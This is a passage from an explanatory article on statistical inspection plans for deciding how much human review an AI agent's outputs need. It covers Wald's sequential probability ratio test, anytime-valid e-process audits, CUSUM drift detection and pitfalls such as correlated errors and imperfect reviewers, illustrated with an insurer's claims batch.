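A low average defect rate can hide a group of outputs that are often wrong. Suppose the insurer's batch contains 1,800 routine claims, of which 0.5% are wrong, and 200 complex ones, of which 20% are wrong. The overall rate is 2.45%, and the (65, 2) plan would accept the batch 79% of the time, even though 40 of the complex claims are wrong. A random sample of 65 would include only about six or seven complex claims.

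The team should therefore treat the two groups as separate batches. Here it would review all 200 complex claims and sample the routine ones. If an error-free inspector checks 65 routine claims, the total is 265 reviews, or 177 hours.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used a similar design to check a benchmark of database questions for faulty reference answers. People examined all 73 questions that an earlier analysis had flagged, plus random samples of 40 from each of two other groups. One of those groups contained 305 questions that had never raised suspicion. The researchers sampled it because reviewing only flagged questions can't show how many defects the flags missed. They also fixed the rule for interpreting the results before anyone labelled a question, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the outcome.

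*Acceptance sampling using judgmental and randomly selected samples* (Sego, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) provides a statistical model for combining items chosen by experts with items chosen at random. Experts choose the items most likely to be bad, the inspector samples randomly from the rest, and the batch passes only if every inspected item is acceptable. One intended use is to show that a building is safe to re-enter after lethal contamination. The model relies on the experts' ability to identify high-risk items. For an AI agent's work, past error rates by type of task would be a better guide to risk than the agent's own confidence.

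### Changed models and repeated inspections

If the agent gets a new model in the middle of a batch, the outputs are no longer produced under the same conditions. Suppose half the outputs come before the change and half after, and the defect rate rises from 1% to 15%. The overall rate is 8%, but an inspector who takes all 65 sampled outputs from the first half would accept the batch 97% of the time. The team should start a new batch whenever the model, instructions or tools change. It should also stop counting clean audits of the old agent towards ending full review of the new one.

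NIST describes skip-lot plans for a steady stream of work, in which the team inspects only a fraction of the batches. After a long run of accepted batches, an insurer might inspect the claims from only one day in five, and return to inspecting every batch after a failure or a change. With the remaining inspections, the insurer could still notice an unannounced decline in quality.

A team also must not keep drawing new samples from a failed batch until one passes, because a batch with 8% defects has a 10% chance of passing one inspection but a 27% chance of passing at least one of three. If the agent redoes the work, the result is a new batch and needs a new sample.

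Correcting only the defects found in the sample hardly improves the batch. If the inspector finds and corrects two defects among 65 outputs, the other 1,935 are unchanged. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026), which removed faulty questions from a benchmark after an audit, notes that estimating the defect rate of the corrected collection requires a fresh sample.

### Rare severe defects

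Every defect counts equally in a sampling plan, but one wrong payment may do more harm than 100 misspelled names. Suppose that 2 of the 2,000 claims contain an error that would ruin a customer. A sample of 65 has a 6% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to check 1,553 claims, and the sample would still often miss the other.

For severe defects, the team has to check every output that could contain one. It can run a simple automated check for that error on the whole batch, such as a rule that stops any payment above a set amount, and have a person review the outputs that fail. Duffuaa and Khan describe similar plans for aircraft and spacecraft components whose failure could cause a disaster. Every part goes through several rounds of inspection, because accepting a faulty part is so much worse than discarding a good one. The insurer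 can still use sampling to check for ordinary mistakes in the same claims.

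## Inspecting outputs one at a time

With a fixed sampling plan, the insurer's reviewer reads about 65 outputs even if the first 40 are perfect. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained of a similar problem in ammunition tests, where an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were unnecessary. Abraham Wald learned of the problem and published a solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945). In his sequential probability ratio test, the inspector reads outputs in random order, updates a score after each one, and stops when the score crosses one of two limits.

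To keep the two decisions apart, this section says that a reviewer accepts or rejects an output, and that a batch passes or fails.

### The running score

The score compares two possible defect rates, here the tolerable 1% and the intolerable 8% from the previous section. Suppose for now that the reviewer makes no mistakes. A rejected output is then eight times as likely at a defect rate of 8% as at 1% (0.08/0.01), and an accepted output is 0.93 times as likely (0.92/0.99). If the outputs are independent, the reviewer can multiply the factors for each output checked. The product is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of all the results so far at 8% divided by their probability at 1%.

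Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. After n outputs, of which r were rejected, the score is

r × ln(0.08/0.01) + (n − r) × ln(0.92/0.99).

Each rejection adds 2.08 to the score and each acceptance subtracts 0.073, so it takes about 28 acceptances to cancel one rejection.

### The two limits

Suppose the batch fails when the likelihood ratio reaches some number B. Every sequence of results that ends there is at least B times as probable at 8% as at 1%. Adding up all such sequences shows that a batch with 8% defects must be at least B times as likely to fail as one with 1%. An 8% batch should fail 90% of the time, so if B is 0.90/0.05, or 18, a 1% batch can fail at most about 5% of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the limit for passing. In logarithms, the limits are

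- fail the batch at ln((1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk) = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89
- pass the batch at ln(consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk)) = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

The inspector doesn't need to calculate logarithms during the review, because the limits translate into counts.

| Outputs rejected so far | Batch passes at output | Batch fails if the latest rejection came by output |
|---|---|---|
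| 0 | 31 | – |
| 1 | 61 | – |
| 2 | 90 | 19 |
| 3 | 119 | 48 |
| 4 | 149 | 78 |

If the first 31 outputs are all correct, the batch passes after 21 hours of reading. The batch fails if the reviewer rejects two of the first 19 outputs, but a single rejection is never enough to fail it.

### How many outputs the test needs

The average number of outputs follows from a result called Wald's identity. The average score at the end of the test equals the average change per output multiplied by the average number of outputs. If P is the probability that the batch passes and d is its true defect rate, then

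average number of outputs = (−2.25 × P + 2.89 × (1 − P)) / (2.08 × d − 0.073 × (1 − d)).

For a batch with 1% defects, P is 0.95. The average final score is −1.99 and the average change per output is −0.052, so the test needs about 39 outputs. For a batch with 8% defects, the average final score is 2.38 and the average change per output is 0.099, so the test needs about 24 outputs.

These averages are too low, because the formula assumes that the score stops exactly on a limit. A rejection adds 2.08 at once and usually carries the score well past the upper limit. Counting every possible sequence gives averages of 41 and 31 outputs. The true risks are also slightly lower than planned, at 2.6% for the producer and 9.9% for the consumer.

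The fixed plan of 65 outputs is a fair comparison because it has almost the same risks. An inspector using it can also stop early on a bad batch, since a third rejected output is enough to reject the batch. Stopping early reduces the fixed plan's average to 36 outputs for a batch with 8% defects, only five more than with Wald's test. Wald's test saves the most on good batches, where it cuts the average from nearly 65 outputs to 41 and saves about 16 hours of reading per batch.

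Savings can be larger under other standards. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), an international standard for factories, puts the maximum saving at 85% for very good batches. It recommends sequential plans only when inspecting an item costs a lot compared with organising the inspection. Agent outputs that take 40 minutes to read and no effort to fetch fit that description. However, sequential inspections are harder to schedule because nobody knows in advance how long they will take.

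### Why no other test does better on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower risks needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, at either of the two rates. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls this result "unexpectedly strong". A test with equal or lower risks can't finish sooner on good batches, on average, even by taking longer on bad ones.

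The theorem applies only if the observations are independent and all have the same probability of a defect, and the test compares two exact rates. It covers only the average number of outputs inspected at those two rates, so it doesn't limit the longest possible inspection. Another test may also need fewer outputs when the true rate lies between 1% and 8%.

### With a reviewer who makes mistakes

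The running example's reviewer would reject 10.7% of outputs from a batch with 1% defects and 15.6% from a batch with 8%. If the test compares these two apparent rates instead, each rejection adds only 0.38 to the score and each acceptance subtracts 0.056. The limits stay the same, so reaching either one takes many more outputs. Wald's formula gives an average of 198 outputs for the good batch and 212 for the bad one.

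That is about half the 410 outputs in the corresponding fixed plan, but reviewing them still takes 132 to 142 hours. Having a second reviewer confirm each rejection before it counts saves more time, as it did with a fixed plan. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and errs independently, the averages fall to 84 outputs for the good batch and 66 for the bad one, which take about 62 and 51 hours, including the second readings.

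### Why repeated looks break a fixed test

Trying several fixed plans in turn passes bad batches more often than using any one of them. The previous section gave three plans that each pass a batch with 8% defects at most 10% of the time: 28 outputs with no rejections, 48 with at most one, and 65 with at most two. Suppose an inspector who hopes to stop early reads 28 outputs and passes the batch if all are correct. Otherwise, they continue to 48 and, if needed, to 65, and pass the batch if it meets the plan at either point. A batch with 8% defects then passes 17% of the time. Adding the next plan, 82 outputs with at most three rejections, raises this to 20%.

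A fixed plan's guarantee accounts for the chance of a misleading sample at a single planned check. Each extra check adds another chance of a mistaken pass, which the inspector never discovers because the inspection ends there. To account for this, Wald's test requires more outputs before a batch can pass. With zero, one or two rejections, it requires 31, 61 or 90 outputs, compared with 28, 48 or 65 under the separate fixed plans.

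Ben-Haim advises students to keep adding measurements until the result is "clear cut", and gives an example in which the probability of a false alarm falls from 14% after five measurements to below 0.2% after eleven. The final figure would be right for a student who had planned on eleven measurements from the start, but not for one who would have stopped at any convincing result. ISO's standard rules out a related mistake by requiring inspectors to choose the type of plan before they start and keep to it.

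### Tests that stay valid at any time

The guarantee of an *anytime-valid* test holds no matter how often someone looks at the results or why they stop. Such a test is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose the inspector starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that at least 8% of outputs are defective. Each accepted output multiplies the money by 0.99/0.92, or 1.076, and each rejected output divides it by eight. If exactly 8% are defective, the average multiplier is 0.92 × 1.076 + 0.08 × 0.125 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If more than 8% are defective, it shrinks on average.

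By a theorem called Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the probability that the dollar *ever* grows to $10 is at most one in ten, even if the inspector never stops betting. The inspector can check the money after every output and pass the batch once it reaches $10, with a consumer's risk of at most 10%. This takes 32 correct outputs in a row. Wald's test uses the same likelihood ratio, inverted, but needs only 31 because its limit is equivalent to $9.50.

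Statisticians call this kind of running total an *e-process*. The inspector may change the size of the bets as they learn more about the batch, but each bet can depend only on past observations, as *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains. The inspector can also multiply results from separate stages. If bets on Monday's outputs turn $1 into $4 and bets on Tuesday's turn another $1 into $3, the combined result is $12 and the batch passes.

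The inspector can stop on Friday, look at the total and continue on Monday without raising the consumer's risk. But the guarantee only limits wrong conclusions. The money may never reach $10, and an inspector who runs out of time before it does hasn't shown whether the batch is good or bad.

Researchers have begun to use these methods to evaluate language models. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average error while the correct labels are still coming in. It combines the labels with easily computed approximate scores, which it prepares before the evaluation. Its error margins stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

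### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026) applies Wald's test to the related question of whether an agent has got worse after a change to its model, instructions or tools. The software runs the agent repeatedly, checks each result automatically, and tests whether the results better fit an acceptable success rate or a lower one. It can also report that the evidence is inconclusive.

The full evaluation used 7,605 runs across five models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code), and cost $227. The comparison of testing methods used four of the models, with 25 repetitions for each of ten pairings of model and task. A fixed test used 100 runs and cost an average of 29 cents, while Wald's test used 22 runs and cost 6 cents. If a person had to spend 40 minutes judging each run, Wald's test would save 52 hours of review.

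But the experiment didn't show that the test can detect a decline in the success rate, because every agent succeeded on every run. With no failures, the score falls by the same amount after each run, so it reached the lower limit at run 22 in every repetition. Like the 31 outputs in the insurer's test, 22 is the number of consecutive successes it takes to end the test. Bhardwaj reports that experiments with deliberately damaged agents are in preparation.

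A real decline would take longer to detect. For a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, Bhardwaj gives an average of 34 runs, but the paper's own formula gives about 54. Even 54 runs is about half the 109 that the paper gives for a fixed test.

Bhardwaj also tested a method that compares "fingerprints" of the runs, which summarise features such as their length and the tools used. Combined with Wald's test, it detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, although the success rate hadn't changed. Detecting such changes may give early warning of a problem, but a longer answer or a different sequence of steps isn't a defect if the result is still correct.

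The paper acknowledges that an AI judge adds its own errors. It suggests calculating the apparent success rate by multiplying the agent's success rate by the judge's accuracy. This leaves out wrong work that the judge accepts, which the earlier formula, pa + (1 − p)b, includes.

### Choosing what to inspect next

Wald's test needs a random sample, but a reviewer who finds two wrong claims about flood damage will want to look at more flood claims. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) describes a test that allows this. The test checks whether the AI system's accuracy falls below a set level in any sizeable group of cases. It doesn't estimate the overall defect rate, because a deliberately chosen sample would distort that estimate.

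The auditor chooses a group before each observation and bets that the system performs poorly there. If the system is good enough in every group, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large gain is evidence of a weak spot. The auditor also bets against the claim that their search has found a weak spot. This second bet starts only after a set number of observations, to give the auditor time to search. If it succeeds, the system passes the audit.

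The simplest version uses Wald's likelihood ratio with a fixed guess at the weak group's accuracy. The best-performing version updates that guess as results come in. It also spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need several attempts before finding the right group.

A test of this approach used 448 science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. In one setting, the required accuracy was 85%, and the simulated system was right on 25% to 40% of chemistry questions and at least 85% of the others. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it in as few as 15 to 25 observations. An auditor who had to learn where to look needed more, but still did much better than plans that fixed the sample in advance, which often passed systems with a serious weakness.

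The second test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system's output matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and fell below the required 83% in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer observations than every other method except an auditor given the weak categories in advance.

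Passing such an audit means only that this auditor didn't find a weak spot. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass shows the system is sound everywhere only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness and the search is long enough. All the auditors in their experiments were programs, and they leave audits involving people to future work. The method also treats each label as correct, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of outputs could appear to find weak spots that don't exist.

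### A defect rate between the two hypotheses

Wald's test works best when the batch is clearly good or clearly bad. At a defect rate of about 3.4%, the effects of acceptances and rejections on the score cancel out on average, so the score doesn't tend toward either limit. The test then needs about 54 outputs on average, and more than 65 in nearly a quarter of cases. About 60% of such batches pass, and chance determines which ones.

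When this happens, the inspector sees a long inspection in which occasional rejections keep the score from reaching either limit. In the simulations by Klie and colleagues, the early-stopping plan took longest on the film reviews under the strict standard for the same reason.

The remedy is to set a maximum before starting. In the insurer's test, the inspector can fail any batch that hasn't passed by output 90. A third rejection then always fails the batch, because a batch with three rejections couldn't pass before output 119. The producer's risk rises from 2.6% to 4.8%, still within the 5% limit, and the consumer's risk is 9.7%, within the 10% limit. The inspector checks an average of 40 outputs for a good batch and 28 for a bad one, slightly fewer than in Wald's original test. This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the producer's risk is higher than in the original test.

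An inspector who gets tired and sets a maximum partway through loses this guarantee. ISO makes the same point about its own plans, which include a maximum from the start.

An arbitrary decision at 3.4% does little harm if the two rates were well chosen, because passing the batch costs almost the same as fully reviewing it near the insurer's 4% threshold for full review.

### Changed models and tasks

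The score includes results from earlier outputs, which is a problem if the agent changes partway through a stream of work. Suppose the first 20 outputs are correct, and then a new model raises the defect rate from 1% to 8%. The stream will pass if the next 11 outputs are also correct, which has a 40% chance of happening, although the test is meant to pass a stream with an 8% defect rate at most 10% of the time.

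A change usually shows up as a cluster of rejections after a long run without any, but the stream may already have passed inspection by then. Any change that would call for a new batch should therefore also reset the score to zero.

AgentAssay can start a test with credit for an agent's earlier results. Bhardwaj warns that this can increase the error rate if the results came from a different version. In the insurer's test, credit for ten correct outputs from the old model would let a new model pass after 21 correct outputs, and one with 8% defective outputs would pass 21% of the time.

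A supplier may also change a model without telling anyone. A team can catch this by continuing to inspect a few outputs and tracking the results on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The chart uses the same score as Wald's test, except that the score never falls below zero, so a long run of acceptances can't offset later rejections. With the alarm threshold set at 2.89, the alarm would sound whenever two rejections had no more than 17 acceptances between them, and sometimes after three or more rejections spaced further apart. At a 1% defect rate, it would sound falsely about once every 700 inspected outputs, and if the rate rose to 8%, it would detect the change after about 28.

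### Correlated outputs

BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the ISO standard, assumes that defects occur randomly and independently. An agent can break this assumption by misreading one rule and repeating the error on ten claims in a row.

Suppose the agent handles claims in groups of ten, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. An inspector who reads the first 31 claims in order sees only four groups, which gives little more evidence than four independent claims would. If 8% of groups are wrong, all four groups are right 72% of the time, so the batch passes at least that often instead of 10% of the time.

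Rejections that come next to each other or have the same cause are a warning sign. For a finished batch, the inspector can fix this by shuffling all 2,000 claims before the review and reading down the list. Two claims from the same group will then rarely appear early on, and the test works as intended. This also answers ISO's concern that a representative sequential sample is awkward to draw from a mixed batch, because shuffling a list of files takes seconds, unlike unpacking crates from several suppliers.

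When outputs keep arriving, the inspector can't shuffle them all before starting. The inspector can instead check one randomly chosen output from each group or agent run, provided the groups are about the same size. If the same misreading affects several groups, the team should wait for a larger batch and shuffle that.

### Misjudged reviewer errors

The test also depends on knowing how often the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and the test doesn't account for this, it will fail nearly every good batch, as a fixed plan would.

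Adjusting for the reviewer's errors helps only if the team knows precisely how often they occur. If the true value of *a* is two percentage points above or below the assumed 90%, the adjusted test makes wrong decisions about as often as the fixed plan. Reading one output at a time therefore saves work but gives no extra protection against a poor estimate of *a*.

The team can't detect the problem from the rejections alone, because a strict reviewer checking a good batch can produce the same results as a lenient reviewer checking a bad one. Someone needs to recheck a random share of both accepted and rejected outputs. If a test or source document can settle every rejection for certain, the only remaining errors are missed defects. If the reviewer misses 20% of defects, a batch then passes after 39 outputs without a confirmed defect, instead of 31.

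The reviewer's standards may also shift during the test. They may hesitate to reject an output if they know that one more rejection will send 2,000 claims to full review, and they may read less carefully when they are one output away from finishing. A colleague can keep the score and tell the reviewer only when to stop.
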